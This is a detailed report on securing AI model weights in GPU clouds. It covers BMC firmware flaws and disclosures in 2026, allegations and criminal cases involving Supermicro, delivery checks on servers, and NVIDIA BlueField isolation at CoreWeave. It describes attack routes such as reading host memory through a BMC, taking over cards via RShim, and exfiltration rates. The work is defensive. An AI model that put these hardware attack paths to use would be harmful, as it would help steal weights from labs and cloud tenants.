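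Fixes for other firmware pass through the same chain. In August 2026 AMD issued a further fix for a flaw in the security processor on its server chips, which it had first patched in 2024. Someone with physical access could bring the flaw back by reinstalling older firmware. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-3033, August 2026* (2026) lists separate BIOS versions with AMD's fix for three generations of motherboards. A provider with servers of different ages has to track and test each version.

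A hyperscaler that writes its own firmware can skip some of these handovers, but owning the firmware doesn't guarantee a good fix. Supermicro issued the updates for its own flaws and still needed three attempts.

### What a compromised BMC can do to the weights

A BMC's console and power controls do not directly reveal the weights of a running model to someone who lacks the lab's passwords. Access to the host's memory matters more, and whether the BMC has it depends on the hardware.

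By 2019, researchers had shown that an older BMC, HPE's iLO 4, can read the host's memory. It has a 16 MB window onto that memory, which it can use without the host's operating system detecting it, and researchers used this kind of access to read the NotPetya malware's keys from a locked machine. The attack is harder on the ASPEED chips in Supermicro's BMCs. Presenting *Lights Out* at DEF CON in August 2026, Moore described it as very close but still unfinished. On the newer AST2600 chip, one path could write to the host's memory but not read it. Writing may be enough, since an attacker who can alter the software on a running host can make that software send out the weights. The host can block some of these attacks by limiting which memory a device may access, if the provider or tenant has turned those limits on.

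A slower attack takes effect the next time the host restarts. A BMC can supply code that the host runs before its operating system loads, and on Dell servers this is a normal product feature. An attacker could use this code to weaken the host and then wait for the lab to load its weights. Secure boot on the host is meant to stop unapproved code at this stage, but a BMC that can rewrite the BIOS may be able to attack secure boot too.

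Removing malware from a BMC is also difficult. iLOBleed, a BMC implant discovered in 2021, faked firmware upgrades while keeping itself in place. Because a compromised BMC can falsely report that an upgrade worked, a reliable check has to come from outside it, such as from a separate chip that reads the flash memory.

An attacker who only wants to cause damage has an easier job. Eclypsium warned that an attacker could use one compromised BMC to make every other vulnerable BMC on the same network segment restart its server repeatedly, and that the operator might have no way to stop it. This could be very expensive for a lab in the middle of a training run, but it would not expose the lab's weights any further.

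### New flaws in 2026

Moore's two talks were the largest disclosure of the year. The work produced 123 confirmed findings, 23 of them critical or high in severity, and 35 draft advisories for eight vendors. runZero, the security company Moore co-founded, named OpenBMC, Supermicro, HPE, Dell and AMI among those affected. Most of the findings require a valid login, but four chains of flaws, across three vendors' firmware, let an attacker without a login gain administrator rights.

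Before this work, an attacker with no credentials could take over about 8% of the devices in Moore's private-network sample, and the new findings raised that to 29%. The sample comes from runZero's customers, not from GPU clouds, so a neocloud's figure could be much better or worse. *Out of band, out of mind* (Kerner, 2026) reports that some affected machines contained a million dollars' worth of GPUs behind a web login with no password. Most of the flaws had no patch at the time.

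Moore also found that some BMCs restore a backup of their settings without checking a signature, and an attacker can use the backup to plant code that survives a factory reset. Supermicro-style signature fixes would not catch this, because the firmware stays genuine and would pass a signature check.

Moore used language models for much of the research. The models processed 38 billion tokens in about a month, roughly half of them to measure how widespread the flaws were. Most of the leads were unproductive, but a small team still found more than a hundred flaws in far less time than Supermicro took to fix one. Attackers can use the same tools, which makes a slow patch chain more dangerous than it was a few years ago.

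Several other flaws became public in 2026:

- Cisco patched a login bypass in its own BMC in April. An attacker could become an administrator by sending a crafted web request, according to Network World (2026).
- In July the open-source cloud project OpenStack disclosed a flaw in Ironic, its software for setting up bare-metal servers. A user with permission to deploy a server could pass commands through Ironic to that server's BMC, as OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026) explains. A firewall would not have stopped this, because the commands came from the provider's own trusted system.
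- A Supermicro server's BMC had a flaw in its email service that let an attacker with administrator rights run commands on it, according to Vulners' *CVE-2026-3820 Supermicro BMC's SMTP service contains a command injection vulnerability*.

### Isolating the management network

Isolation is the most useful defence because it works against flaws nobody has found yet. runZero's *Latest AMI MegaRAC BMC vulnerabilities* recommends a dedicated management network, as NVIDIA does. Moore also advises giving every BMC its own virtual network where possible, so that an intruder who takes over one cannot reach the others.

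Some servers let the BMC share a network port with the host. If the BMC's settings reset, it may pick up an address on the tenant's network or even the public internet, which Kerner gives as a common reason for exposed BMCs. A separate port with its own cable avoids this.

Moore also advises operators to turn off IPMI and use Redfish, its newer web-based replacement. This removes the password weakness and most of the new flaws, but the AMI bypass was in Redfish, so operators still need the network restrictions. Network rules also don't cover the internal channel from the host, which the provider has to disable separately.

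With the provider's permission, a customer can test part of this by trying to reach the BMC from a rented bare-metal server, both through the internal channel and over the network. If either attempt works, the provider has a problem it can fix without a custom chip.

### Turning on the root of trust

Ivanov advises buyers to enable root-of-trust features on hardware that supports them, such as boards with the AST2600. This is good advice despite the X13SEM-F, since checking the bootloader is better than checking nothing. But "has a root of trust" is too vague for a purchase contract. A buyer should ask whether verification continues through the kernel and file system, whether the system blocks old firmware versions, and whether a component outside the BMC can report what the BMC is running. Google's Titan and Microsoft's Cerberus were built to check BMC firmware from outside the BMC.

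### OpenBMC

OpenBMC is open-source, Linux-based firmware for BMCs. Moore thinks it is probably the future of the field. Supermicro, Dell and NVIDIA use it in some products, and so do hyperscalers. Anyone can read the code, and a provider with the right engineers can fix a flaw without waiting for AMI or a server maker, or remove features it doesn't use, such as IPMI.

OpenBMC has had serious bugs even though its code is open. Google's researchers found a login bypass in its IPMI code in 2021, also with a severity of 10.0. In September 2026, a runZero article also called *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) disclosed another critical login bypass and a flaw that gives a user higher privileges. OpenBMC also treats commands from the host's internal channel as coming from an administrator unless the operator turns on a filter. Many companies build on the same code, so one mistake can affect all of them.

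The main benefit of OpenBMC is that patches pass through fewer parties before they reach the servers, but a provider gets this benefit only if its servers accept firmware the provider has built. A root of trust that accepts only the server maker's signature would reject the provider's fix along with an attacker's code. A neocloud that wants control over its BMCs has to negotiate the signing keys before it buys the servers. It also needs staff who can maintain the firmware and protect the keys. A neocloud without such staff is probably better off with the server maker's version and a contractual deadline for security updates, perhaps with an outside audit of the firmware.

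## Supermicro and the supply chain of AI servers

A neocloud that runs a server maker's firmware also depends on that maker's factories, staff and suppliers. Supermicro has attracted more suspicion than most server makers. Bloomberg reported that Chinese spies had hidden chips on its boards, US prosecutors charged one of its co-founders with conspiring to divert servers to China, and its auditor resigned during an audit. Only Bloomberg's reports are about tampering, though people often cite all three together as reasons to distrust a Supermicro server.

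### Bloomberg's reports of hidden chips

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that a rice-sized spy chip had ended up on Supermicro motherboards and sent data to the Chinese military (summarised in Krebs on Security, 2018). Such a chip could sit on the wiring between a flash chip and the processor that reads it, and change some of the firmware as it passes. Google puts its Titan chip in the same position to guard against such changes. The attack is therefore technically plausible, but whether it happened is disputed.

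One official told Bloomberg that the operation had reached almost 30 companies, including a major bank. Bloomberg also reported, as quoted by HSToday, that three senior Apple insiders said the company found malicious chips in the summer of 2015. Apple, which had planned to order more than 30,000 Supermicro servers, cut ties with Supermicro in 2016 for what it called unrelated reasons.

Apple, Amazon and Supermicro all issued detailed denials. AWS said it had never found modified hardware or malicious chips on Supermicro boards in its own systems or those of its subsidiary Elemental, according to CyberScoop's *DHS, Apple push back on Bloomberg supply chain story*. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre both said they had "no reason to doubt" the companies. The FBI declined to comment. That December, an outside firm found no malicious hardware in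 Supermicro's current or older boards, according to a Reuters report quoted in iMore's *Did China hardware-hack Supermicro servers used by Apple and Amazon?* (2018).

The security expert Bruce Schneier didn't believe the story either. In *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story* (2018), he argued that if spies had put chips on boards in large numbers, someone would already have published a photo of one, and that there were easier and less obvious ways to plant a backdoor.

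Bloomberg returned to the subject in February 2021. It now cited 14 former law enforcement and intelligence officials, and described an FBI counterintelligence investigation that began around 2012 and monitored a small group of Supermicro workers. Vumetric (2021) lists the three incidents at the centre of the new report:

- In 2010 the Defense Department found thousands of its computers sending military network data to China, because of code hidden in the chips that handle start-up.
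- In 2014 Intel found that a Chinese group had entered its network through a server that downloaded malware from a supplier's update site.
- In 2015 the FBI warned several companies about an extra chip in one manufacturer's servers.

Bloomberg did not accuse Supermicro of wrongdoing. According to Data Center Dynamics, the working theory was that the Chinese government had infiltrated the company or one of its manufacturing partners. Jay Tabb, a former FBI official and a named source in Bloomberg's *The Long Hack*, said China had been doing this for a long time but would not discuss details of the investigation.

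Supermicro (2021) called Bloomberg's report a "mishmash" of old and inaccurate allegations, and quoted the NSA as saying that it could not confirm the incident Bloomberg described. Fortune (2021) reported that the security researcher Matt Tait objected to third- and fourth-hand sourcing for so large a claim and challenged Bloomberg to publish any documents it had. But Schneier's *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems* repeated the new report's main claims as fact, so he seems to have changed his mind.

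Nobody has since publicly shown an altered board, or published a photograph of one or an official document that confirms the story. After eight years, this is strong evidence against the 2018 version, because an operation that reached 30 companies would have left many boards to find. It is much weaker evidence against the possibility that someone altered a few servers to reach a single target.

### Earlier problems with Supermicro software

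The evidence of problems with the company's software is better. Amazon acknowledged in 2018 that it had found vulnerabilities in Supermicro's software, but not its hardware, and Facebook found malware in Supermicro software and removed the servers from its data centres, according to The Verge Today (2018). Apple has said that it found an infected driver on one Supermicro server in a laboratory in 2016 and judged the infection to be accidental.

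Supermicro has partly addressed the Intel incident. It says an Intel employee once raised a question that Supermicro could not verify, and that it took precautions anyway. Security Informed reports that the company has also retired the update site and moved to HTTPS downloads. HTTPS keeps someone on the network from altering a download, but it doesn't help if an intruder replaces the files on the site. The firmware's signature is meant to protect against that, but until January 2026 an attacker could trick some Supermicro BMCs into accepting altered firmware as genuine. An attacker who could use those flaws didn't need a hidden chip, which would cost more and leave physical evidence.

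### Smuggling cases

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of Supermicro, along with a manager in its Taiwan office and a contractor. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* sets out the alleged scheme:

1. A company in Southeast Asia ordered about $2.5 billion of GPU servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. The defendants helped prepare false documents so that Supermicro would approve the orders.
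2. Supermicro shipped the servers, often from the United States by way of Taiwan.
3. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China, which US law forbids without a licence.
4. For inspections, the defendants filled warehouses with thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas of the ones they had shipped.

The contractor, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is set for March 2027. The manager was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro itself, and they describe its compliance team as one of the parties deceived.

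In a separate case, prosecutors in Taiwan in August charged nine people, including one from NVIDIA and two from Supermicro's Taiwan unit, over servers with NVIDIA's B300 chips. The Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that 74 of the servers reached China, 50 of them through Indonesia, and that another 56 never left Taiwan. Eight of the nine people are charged with breach of trust and document forgery (Taipei Times, 2026). Supermicro describes the two people from its Taiwan unit as former employees and says its cooperation led to their arrest.

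The charges allege that working servers were sent to the wrong country, not that anyone altered hardware or firmware, so a customer whose server arrived as ordered is no worse off. But the cases are relevant to how well Supermicro's internal controls constrain its own senior people. If the indictment is right, a board member got false paperwork past the compliance team for well over a year. A large buyer should ask whether the staff who hold the firmware signing keys work under stricter controls.

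### Auditors and internal investigations

Supermicro has had accounting trouble twice. An investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ended in 2020 with a $17.5 million settlement, and Nasdaq temporarily delisted the company's shares. Liaw left the company during that episode, returned as a consultant in 2021 and rejoined the board in December 2023. In 2024, the auditor EY resigned mid-audit. According to *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026), a board-led review then found no evidence of fraud but recommended immediately replacing the chief financial officer, who was still in the job 20 months later.

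That review also examined 11 export transactions and found no sign that anyone had tried to get around export controls, although the alleged smuggling was under way at the time, according to dates in the court records. Supermicro (2026) said that a second internal investigation, which ended in August 2026, found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme, and that the company had disciplined or dismissed staff in sales, technical support and business development. Its published findings cover exports and accounts, not product security. The company still faces requests for documents from the SEC and a federal grand jury. Law360's *Super Micro Fraud Suit Dismissed Over Vague Allegations* reports that a judge has, for now, dismissed one shareholder suit over the company's accounting as too vague.

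A server needs firmware fixes for years after its sale, and a maker in serious financial or legal trouble may be slow to supply them. This is a more practical concern than malware on the motherboard, which doesn't follow from misstated revenue. The 2024 review is also a reason for buyers to rely on tests they can run themselves rather than accept a company's internal investigation as proof about its products.

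### Who buys from which maker

Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, told a Senate committee in December 2026 that NVIDIA usually sells chips to computer makers, which combine them with other companies' parts and sell the finished machines to data centres or cloud providers (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026).

AI developers that rent their servers leave the choice of maker to the provider. In July 2025 Dell announced that it had delivered NVIDIA's GB300 systems to CoreWeave, and a month later Supermicro announced that Lambda was using its Blackwell servers. Nebius designs its own servers. A developer can't tell from such announcements which machines it will get, so it has to ask its provider. xAI builds its own data centres, and Elon Musk said in 2024 that Dell was assembling half of the racks for its first large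 cluster and Supermicro the other half.

Supermicro's sales are concentrated in a few large buyers. Its *Form 10-K* (2025) reports more than 1,000 customers, four of which each accounted for at least 10% of sales, or at least 40% together. Customers of that size can probably bargain over signing keys and security deadlines. A small neocloud has less leverage and may buy through a distributor or reseller, which adds another company that handles the servers.

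Supermicro builds most of its systems in San Jose and also assembles and tests servers in Taiwan, the Netherlands and Malaysia. Many parts pass through other companies first. One of them, Ablecom, which has ties to Supermicro's insiders, coordinates chassis manufacturing and stores components from various suppliers before they go to Supermicro's factories. Someone could in principle swap a part at any of these stops, and the same must be true of the supply chains of Dell and its competitors.

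### Checks on delivery

A buyer can ask for component certificates, which Dell, for example, offers. The factory records the identity of each part it installs and signs the list, and the buyer's software compares that list with the parts in the delivered server. This check catches a drive or network card swapped in transit, but it misses anything done before the factory signed the list, a genuine part with altered firmware, and an extra chip that the software can't detect. Its reliability also depends on how each part is identified, because a serial number is easier to copy than a key inside a chip. In the smuggling case, Sun and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the dummy servers.

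Measuring the firmware on arrival detects some of what certificates miss. The buyer hashes each flash chip's contents and compares the result with the maker's approved value, without relying on the BMC to report the contents. A technician can read the chip directly with an external device, which is reliable but slow, or a separate root of trust can read it automatically. Neither method detects code that someone planted before the maker signed the firmware.

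Reflashing overwrites the firmware with a fresh copy, whether or not anything looks wrong. It is probably the best value of these measures because it removes most altered firmware without anyone having to detect it. The fresh copy should not come from the server's own delivery, and the technician should again bypass the BMC. However, a server has many devices with firmware, and GPUs, drives and network cards each need their own tools. Reflashing also can't rewrite boot ROM or remove an added chip.

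For an added chip the buyer needs physical inspection, by comparing photographs or X-rays of the board with a known good one. This misses a malicious chip that looks like the part it replaces, and of course any change to firmware. It is also too slow for every server, so buyers inspect a sample. Suppose a neocloud takes apart 50 servers out of a delivery of 1,000. If someone altered 100 of them, the chance that the sample contains none is roughly

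0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005,

or half a percent. If someone altered only one, the chance of finding it is 50 ÷ 1,000, or 5%. Sampling is therefore a good defence against the mass operation Bloomberg described in 2018 and a poor one against an attacker who needs a single inference server.

Buying from a second maker is useful in other ways. It keeps the neocloud in business if one maker stops shipping or has an unpatched flaw, but it can make theft easier. If each maker independently has a small chance *q* of delivering a compromised server, the chance that at least one does is

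1 − (1 − *q*)² ≈ 2*q*,

and a thief needs only one server that holds the full weights. A lab can avoid this by keeping its most valuable models on one maker's machines. The two makers may not be very independent anyway, since the MegaRAC login bypass affected servers from several companies at once. Apple's demand for two independent roots of trust on the same component is better for secrecy, because an attacker has to defeat both.

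All of these checks together can still miss an attack in which a well-funded attacker alters one chip before the maker signs off on it. The remaining defence is a strict limit on outgoing traffic in the provider's switches, since an implant still has to send the weights out of the network.

### Hyperscalers and their contract manufacturers

Hyperscalers design many of their own boards but hire contract manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wiwynn to build them. Supermicro lists these companies among its competitors. Like Supermicro, they buy parts from many suppliers, so an implant is about as feasible in a hyperscaler's custom board as in a commodity server.

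The hyperscalers' advantage is in detecting tampering. A company that designed the board knows what every part is for and can give inspectors the original drawings, whereas a neocloud usually has to ask the manufacturer for a reference to compare against. Google can also recognise a counterfeit Titan chip. Nitro and Titan keep checking firmware after delivery, but a neocloud that tests servers only when they arrive would miss later changes.

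These advantages apply only to machines that a hyperscaler designed. The boards in Bloomberg's 2018 report were Supermicro's, and AWS's denial had to cover Elemental's systems because Amazon had acquired Elemental, which used those boards. Hyperscalers also buy the GPUs in most of their AI servers from NVIDIA, as neoclouds do, and neither group can inspect the inside of the chips.

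## NVIDIA BlueField cards as the tenant boundary at CoreWeave

Neoclouds don't design their own offload cards, but they can buy them from the company that makes their GPUs. CoreWeave rents out bare-metal servers and uses NVIDIA's BlueField cards to isolate its customers from one another. *ClusterMAX 2.0*, SemiAnalysis' independent review of GPU clouds, puts this approach in the same class as AWS's Nitro and Azure Boost. It adds that even a customer who rents an entire data centre needs such a boundary, because its interns, consultants and academic partners shouldn't all be able to reach the same machines.

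SemiAnalysis reports that every CoreWeave server has a BlueField card, and CoreWeave's *Powering the Future of Innovation* claims the same. But in its security documentation, last modified in September 2026, CoreWeave promises the cards' protections only on "supported Nodes", so customers should ask whether the machines they will rent are supported.

### A second computer in the server

BlueField is a network card with a small server built into it. The card has its own Arm processor cores, memory, storage and BMC, and runs its own copy of Linux. A machine with two BlueField-3 cards, such as the DGX B300, therefore contains at least six computers that need patches: the host, the host's BMC, and the Arm system and BMC on each card.

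The card's BMC is an ASPEED AST2600, which many newer servers also use as their BMC. According to NVIDIA's *BlueField Management*, the BMC has a root of trust for its firmware and a separate power input, so it can restart the card even when the card's Linux has crashed. It connects to the provider's management network through a 1 Gb/s port, which administrators can also use to log in to the card's Linux.

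In NIC (network interface card) mode, a BlueField-3's Arm cores are inactive and the card works like an ordinary network card. In DPU mode, the Arm cores control everything that passes between the host and the network, so only this mode is useful as a tenant boundary.

### A packet's route to the tenant's network

Suppose a tenant has two servers in one private network, and the first sends data to the second. NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation* explains how packets move through the card, and NVIDIA's *Network Isolation* explains how the card separates customers. Together they give roughly this sequence:

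1. The first server passes the packet to its BlueField card, which looks to the host like a normal network card.
2. The card contains a hardware switch. The switch has no rule for this connection yet, so it sends the packet to the Arm cores.
3. Software on the Arm cores checks the packet against the tenant's firewall rules. It then looks up the destination in a routing table that belongs to this tenant's network alone.
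4. The card wraps the packet in an outer packet with a VXLAN tag, a number that identifies the tenant's network, and addresses it to the card in the second server.
5. The data centre's switches forward the outer packet.
6. The second card uses the tag to find the right network, removes the wrapping and delivers the original packet to its host.

The Arm cores on the first card also add a rule for this connection to the hardware switch. Later packets then skip the Arm cores, which would otherwise slow them down.

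A VXLAN tag has 24 bits, so one data centre can have up to about 16.8 million separate networks, compared with 4,096 using the older 12-bit VLAN tags. The separate routing tables also let two customers use the same internal addresses without reaching each other's machines.

When the card starts up, it blocks the host's network access only until the Arm cores have loaded a set of default rules. The rules that separate this tenant from others may arrive later, so the provider has to keep the host off the network until they do. The provider's rules can also block tenant traffic to the management network, which is one of the ways to reach a BMC.

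VXLAN separates traffic but doesn't encrypt it, so someone who controlled a switch or tapped a cable could read a checkpoint on its way to storage. BlueField has circuits for encrypting network traffic, and CoreWeave lists encryption among the jobs its cards can do. But CoreWeave doesn't promise to encrypt all traffic between servers, while AWS makes that promise for compatible Nitro cards. A lab should encrypt its own traffic unless CoreWeave confirms that the cards do it.

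The card is also a good place for a limit on outgoing data. NVIDIA's account of CoreWeave's network describes an internet gateway that runs on BlueField. If a gateway allowed an inference server to send only 10 Mb/s to the internet, stealing a one-terabyte model that way would take

8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁷ = 800,000 seconds,

or about nine days, instead of 80 seconds at 100 Gb/s. Ten megabits a second is still enough for roughly 200,000 words of English text a second, before overheads. A customer would probably have to ask for such a limit.

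### Nimbus

CoreWeave runs its cards with software called Nimbus. According to CoreWeave, Nimbus consists of an operator (a program that keeps a system in its intended state) that runs on each card and a controller that runs in the management cluster of the company's Kubernetes service. CoreWeave treats the cards as members of its Kubernetes system, much like the servers.

Nimbus connects each new server to an internal cluster for preparation. Once a customer has the server and asks for a private network, Nimbus writes the network's rules directly onto the server's BlueField card. It also checks that the server has the right network settings, that it has joined the right customer's cluster and private networks, and that the card is running the correct firmware.

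This gives a bare-metal customer the separate networks that a cloud company would normally enforce in a hypervisor.

CoreWeave has moved isolation decisions from the top-of-rack switches to the BlueField cards, and the switches now only forward packets. This makes the network simpler to run, but isolation now depends heavily on the cards. A tenant who took over a card might be able to send packets with another customer's tag, and the switches would not block those packets. A cautious provider could add a second check in the switches.

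Outsiders have confirmed little of this. SemiAnalysis confirms that CoreWeave uses the cards for private networks and encryption. The description of the VXLAN design comes from CoreWeave and from a customer success story published by NVIDIA. Only CoreWeave describes the operator, the controller and the firmware checks, and it doesn't explain how the firmware checks work. If the operator on the card just reports a version number, an altered card could report a false one. A signed measurement from the card's hardware would be much better evidence, and NVIDIA's datasheet lists this kind of attestation among BlueField's features.

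### Host-trusted mode and zero-trust mode

NVIDIA ships the DPU models of BlueField in host-trusted mode, in which the card accepts management commands from the host's administrator. This is reasonable in a company's own data centre, where the same staff manage both the server and the card. In a GPU cloud, as Nanos and colleagues point out, the host's administrator is often the tenant, whose access the card is supposed to restrict.

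The host manages the card through RShim, which runs over the PCIe connection. According to NVIDIA's *SoC Management Interface (RShim)*, an administrator can use it to open the card's console, restart its Arm cores, log in over a private network link and install a complete new operating system. Logging in requires a password, but a tenant who can replace the operating system doesn't need the existing password. The tenant may not even need altered software, because the installer accepts a settings file along with the image. A genuine, signed NVIDIA image with the tenant's own settings could be enough to take over the card.

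A cruder attack is to switch the card to NIC mode, which an administrator on the host can do by default in host-trusted mode. After a power cycle, the Arm cores stay off, and the firewall and VXLAN tags that depend on them are gone. The tenant's reach would then depend on the switches.

Zero-trust mode closes these routes. The card still runs in DPU mode, but the provider can apply five restrictions to the host:

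- RShim is off.
- The host cannot install firmware on the card.
- The host cannot make itself the owner of a network port.
- The host cannot read the card's hardware counters, which record activity on the card.
- The host cannot use the card's tracer, a debugging function.

The host also cannot turn zero-trust mode off. The provider manages the card from its Arm cores or through its BMC.

NVIDIA lets operators set these restrictions individually, so two providers could both advertise zero-trust mode but have different protections. NVIDIA's example command has options for four of the restrictions but none for firmware installation, which the mode may restrict automatically. A customer should ask about RShim and firmware installation, since these give the most control over the card.

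A bare-metal tenant can check some of this without the provider's help. If RShim is off, the host should have no working management link to the card. When zero-trust mode is on, NVIDIA's configuration tool, run on the host, also marks the card's mode as read-only. But it doesn't show whether an earlier tenant altered the card before the provider turned on zero-trust mode.

The server's own BMC can also turn RShim access back on with commands that NVIDIA documents, but the card accepts them only from a "trusted" BMC. Because BMCs have a record of security flaws, a provider should configure its cards not to trust the BMC, or at least treat a BMC intrusion as a possible intrusion on the card.

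### The open path that testers found in 2026

In their 2026 tests, Nanos and colleagues checked for RShim from inside the tenant's environment at a handful of providers and found the path open on at least one host. They don't name the provider or report using the path to enter the card. The finding shows that a commercial cloud can leave a dangerous default in place, but the sample is too small to estimate how often this happens.

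Nothing connects the finding to CoreWeave. CoreWeave says its cards' Arm processors are isolated from the host, which would not be true if RShim were open, but it doesn't name the mode or list the restrictions in its description of Nimbus. CoreWeave should be able to tell a customer easily which restrictions it applies.

An open path also makes other bugs easier to exploit. Nanos and colleagues give the example of CVE-2025-23299, a flaw in a management interface of NVIDIA's BlueField and ConnectX network cards that could let a highly privileged local user run their own code. A bare-metal tenant is such a user, though NVIDIA's advisory doesn't say that the flaw is in RShim.

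Wiping the host doesn't erase the card's own storage, so altered card software remains. Nanos and colleagues therefore advise providers to reinstall the card's firmware and operating system between tenants, as well as closing the path. Reinstalling adds some time to each changeover but requires no new hardware.

NVIDIA's *Operational Principles*, which describes its software for running bare-metal servers, claims that nothing on the host can influence or compromise BlueField. This claim is wrong for host-trusted mode. It is a reasonable goal in zero-trust mode, but any bug in the card that a host can trigger would make it false.

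### DOCA Platform Framework

CoreWeave has enough engineers to write Nimbus. For providers that don't, NVIDIA offers the DOCA Platform Framework (DPF), which installs and manages software on large numbers of BlueField cards. DOCA is NVIDIA's software toolkit for these cards.

In DPF's zero-trust mode, the provider manages each card through the card's BMC and a separate management network, and the card appears to the host as only a normal network card. NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with VPC OVN DPU service* (2025) is a step-by-step guide for four bare-metal servers. The administrator puts two servers in a "red" private network and two in a "blue" one, then tests that servers can communicate within each network but not between them. This is a good test for any provider to run on its own equipment, but it covers only ordinary traffic, not attacks on the card. NVIDIA also publishes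 DPF guides for host-trusted mode, so a provider that uses DPF may not be using the safer zero-trust mode.

The zero-trust guide tells the administrator to replace the factory password on the cards' BMCs, but also to use the same administrator password on every card that DPF manages. Anyone who had that password and could reach the management network could then log in to all of those cards. Nanos and colleagues found a similar weakness on one cluster, which used a single key for every host. A provider that follows the guide should put a gateway with short-lived credentials in front of the cards' BMCs.

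### Staff access and encryption keys

Zero-trust mode protects the provider from the tenant. It does little to protect the tenant from the provider, whose staff can still log in to the card. NVIDIA's *FAQs* for its bare-metal software suggest logging in to investigate when a fault isn't obvious from the card's status reports. AWS claims that nobody can do this on a Nitro host.

Because of where the card sits, someone who logs in and takes control of it can change the firewall rules and copy any traffic the tenant hasn't encrypted. The card may also be able to read the host's memory. Argus, an NVIDIA program for BlueField, does this to detect attacks. According to NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with HBN and Argus DPU Services* (2026), Argus examines pieces of the host's memory from the card, without any software on the host or any action by the user. It can list the running programs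 and the network connections they have opened.

This helps against an intruder on a tenant's server, since malware on the host can't easily switch Argus off. But the model's weights pass through the same memory on their way to the GPUs, and a dishonest employee with full control of the card could try to read them with similar methods. A tenant that controls the operating system may be able to prevent this by limiting which memory the card can access, though this would presumably also stop Argus from inspecting that memory. CoreWeave doesn't list Argus among the functions of Nimbus. A lab should ask every BlueField provider whether it runs Argus and who can see the results.

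BlueField could hold encryption keys much as a Nitro card does, since it has encryption circuits and can manage a host's connection to networked storage. Whether the keys stay on the card depends on the provider's software. CoreWeave says that its object storage, where a customer might keep checkpoints, encrypts stored data and lets customers manage their own keys. The company doesn't say that the keys stay on the cards while the data are in use. Even if they did, their security would still depend on how secure the logins to the card are.

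### Traffic between GPUs

BlueField-3 normally handles only the frontend network, while the GPUs exchange data over the backend network, through other cards. On a DGX B300, the eight cluster network cards can carry 8 × 800 = 6,400 Gb/s, while two BlueField-3 cards can carry at most 2 × 400 = 800 Gb/s. The share of the network capacity that bypasses BlueField is therefore at least

6,400 ÷ (6,400 + 800) ≈ 89%,

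about the same as the share that NVIDIA's cards carry on Google's A4X Max.

According to NVIDIA, CoreWeave has used NVIDIA's Quantum-2 InfiniBand, a fast type of network that doesn't use VXLAN, for this traffic. A program called Unified Fabric Manager separates the tenants by giving each one's ports a numbered key, and only ports with the same key can communicate. Another program divides up NVLink. Nanos and colleagues found errors in the InfiniBand keys. A provider can therefore configure BlueField correctly and still leave its tenants exposed on the backend network.

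A thief would usually still have to send a stolen model out through the frontend network. But if the backend network separates tenants badly, another tenant could steal the weights over it and send them out through their own card, under their own rules, so a limit on the victim's outgoing traffic would not help.

### BlueField-4 and Astra

NVIDIA's answer is a newer card, BlueField-4, and a design called the Advanced Secure Trusted Resource Architecture, or Astra. NVIDIA announced Astra at the CES trade show in 2026 for its Vera Rubin NVL72 machines, which carry traffic between GPUs over network cards called ConnectX-9 SuperNICs. On earlier machines, host software configures such cards, so a bare-metal tenant could interfere with the settings that separate it from other tenants.

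NVIDIA says Astra changes this by giving each SuperNIC a dedicated connection to the BlueField-4. The provider sends its rules through the management port to the BlueField-4, which programs the SuperNICs to enforce them in hardware. The tenant can send data through a SuperNIC but cannot see or change its configuration.

GPU traffic does not pass through BlueField-4 itself, which couldn't carry it at full speed. The card carries 800 Gb/s, half of the 1,600 Gb/s that each GPU has on AWS's version of the same NVIDIA system. AWS sends GPU traffic through its Nitro cards instead. Astra gives other providers something similar without requiring them to design a card.

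Astra leaves some gaps. NVIDIA claims that with Astra, the card for the first time controls all network traffic in and out of the server, but this doesn't appear to include NVLink, which has its own management software. NVIDIA also presents Astra as a design for Ethernet, so a provider with an InfiniBand backend may still depend on keys. Because one card controls both networks, an attacker who takes over a BlueField-4 could change the rules on both. Zero-trust mode and control over staff logins therefore matter more than on BlueField-3.

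For now the evidence for Astra comes from NVIDIA. CoreWeave has said that it will use Astra to strengthen isolation between its customers, but a customer renting Vera Rubin machines should confirm that Astra is in use. NVIDIA's *FAQs* still list tenant separation on Ethernet backends as part of a future release of its bare-metal software.

### BlueField and Nitro on the six protections

In the article *Build your own bare metal cloud with NVIDIA DPF Zero Trust*, the software vendor Spectro Cloud promises "AWS Nitro-style zero trust isolation" on a company's own servers. The comparison to Nitro is fair for frontend network rules but weaker elsewhere.

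| Protection | AWS Nitro | BlueField in zero-trust mode |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware integrity | The Controller checks the main board's firmware before the processors start | The card checks its own firmware; the server has to check the rest |
| Contained BMC | The Controller is the only gateway, and AWS firewalls the host's connection to the BMC | The card can block network traffic from the tenant to the BMC, but not the host's internal channel |
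| Rules outside the tenant's reach | On the cards, including for traffic between GPU servers | On the card for frontend traffic; Astra extends this to the SuperNICs |
| No staff access | No login to the host, according to AWS and its contract | Staff can log in to the card |
| Keys off the host | In the Nitro cards' volatile memory | Possible, but depends on the provider's software |
| Evidence for the customer | A design review and a contract clause, but no direct check of the cards | A tenant can check the mode from the host; the card can sign measurements of its firmware, but the provider decides who sees them |

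The largest difference is that BlueField doesn't control the host server's firmware, BMC or reset. It is a plug-in card and is not on the wires between the flash chips and the processors, where Titan and the Nitro Security Chip sit.

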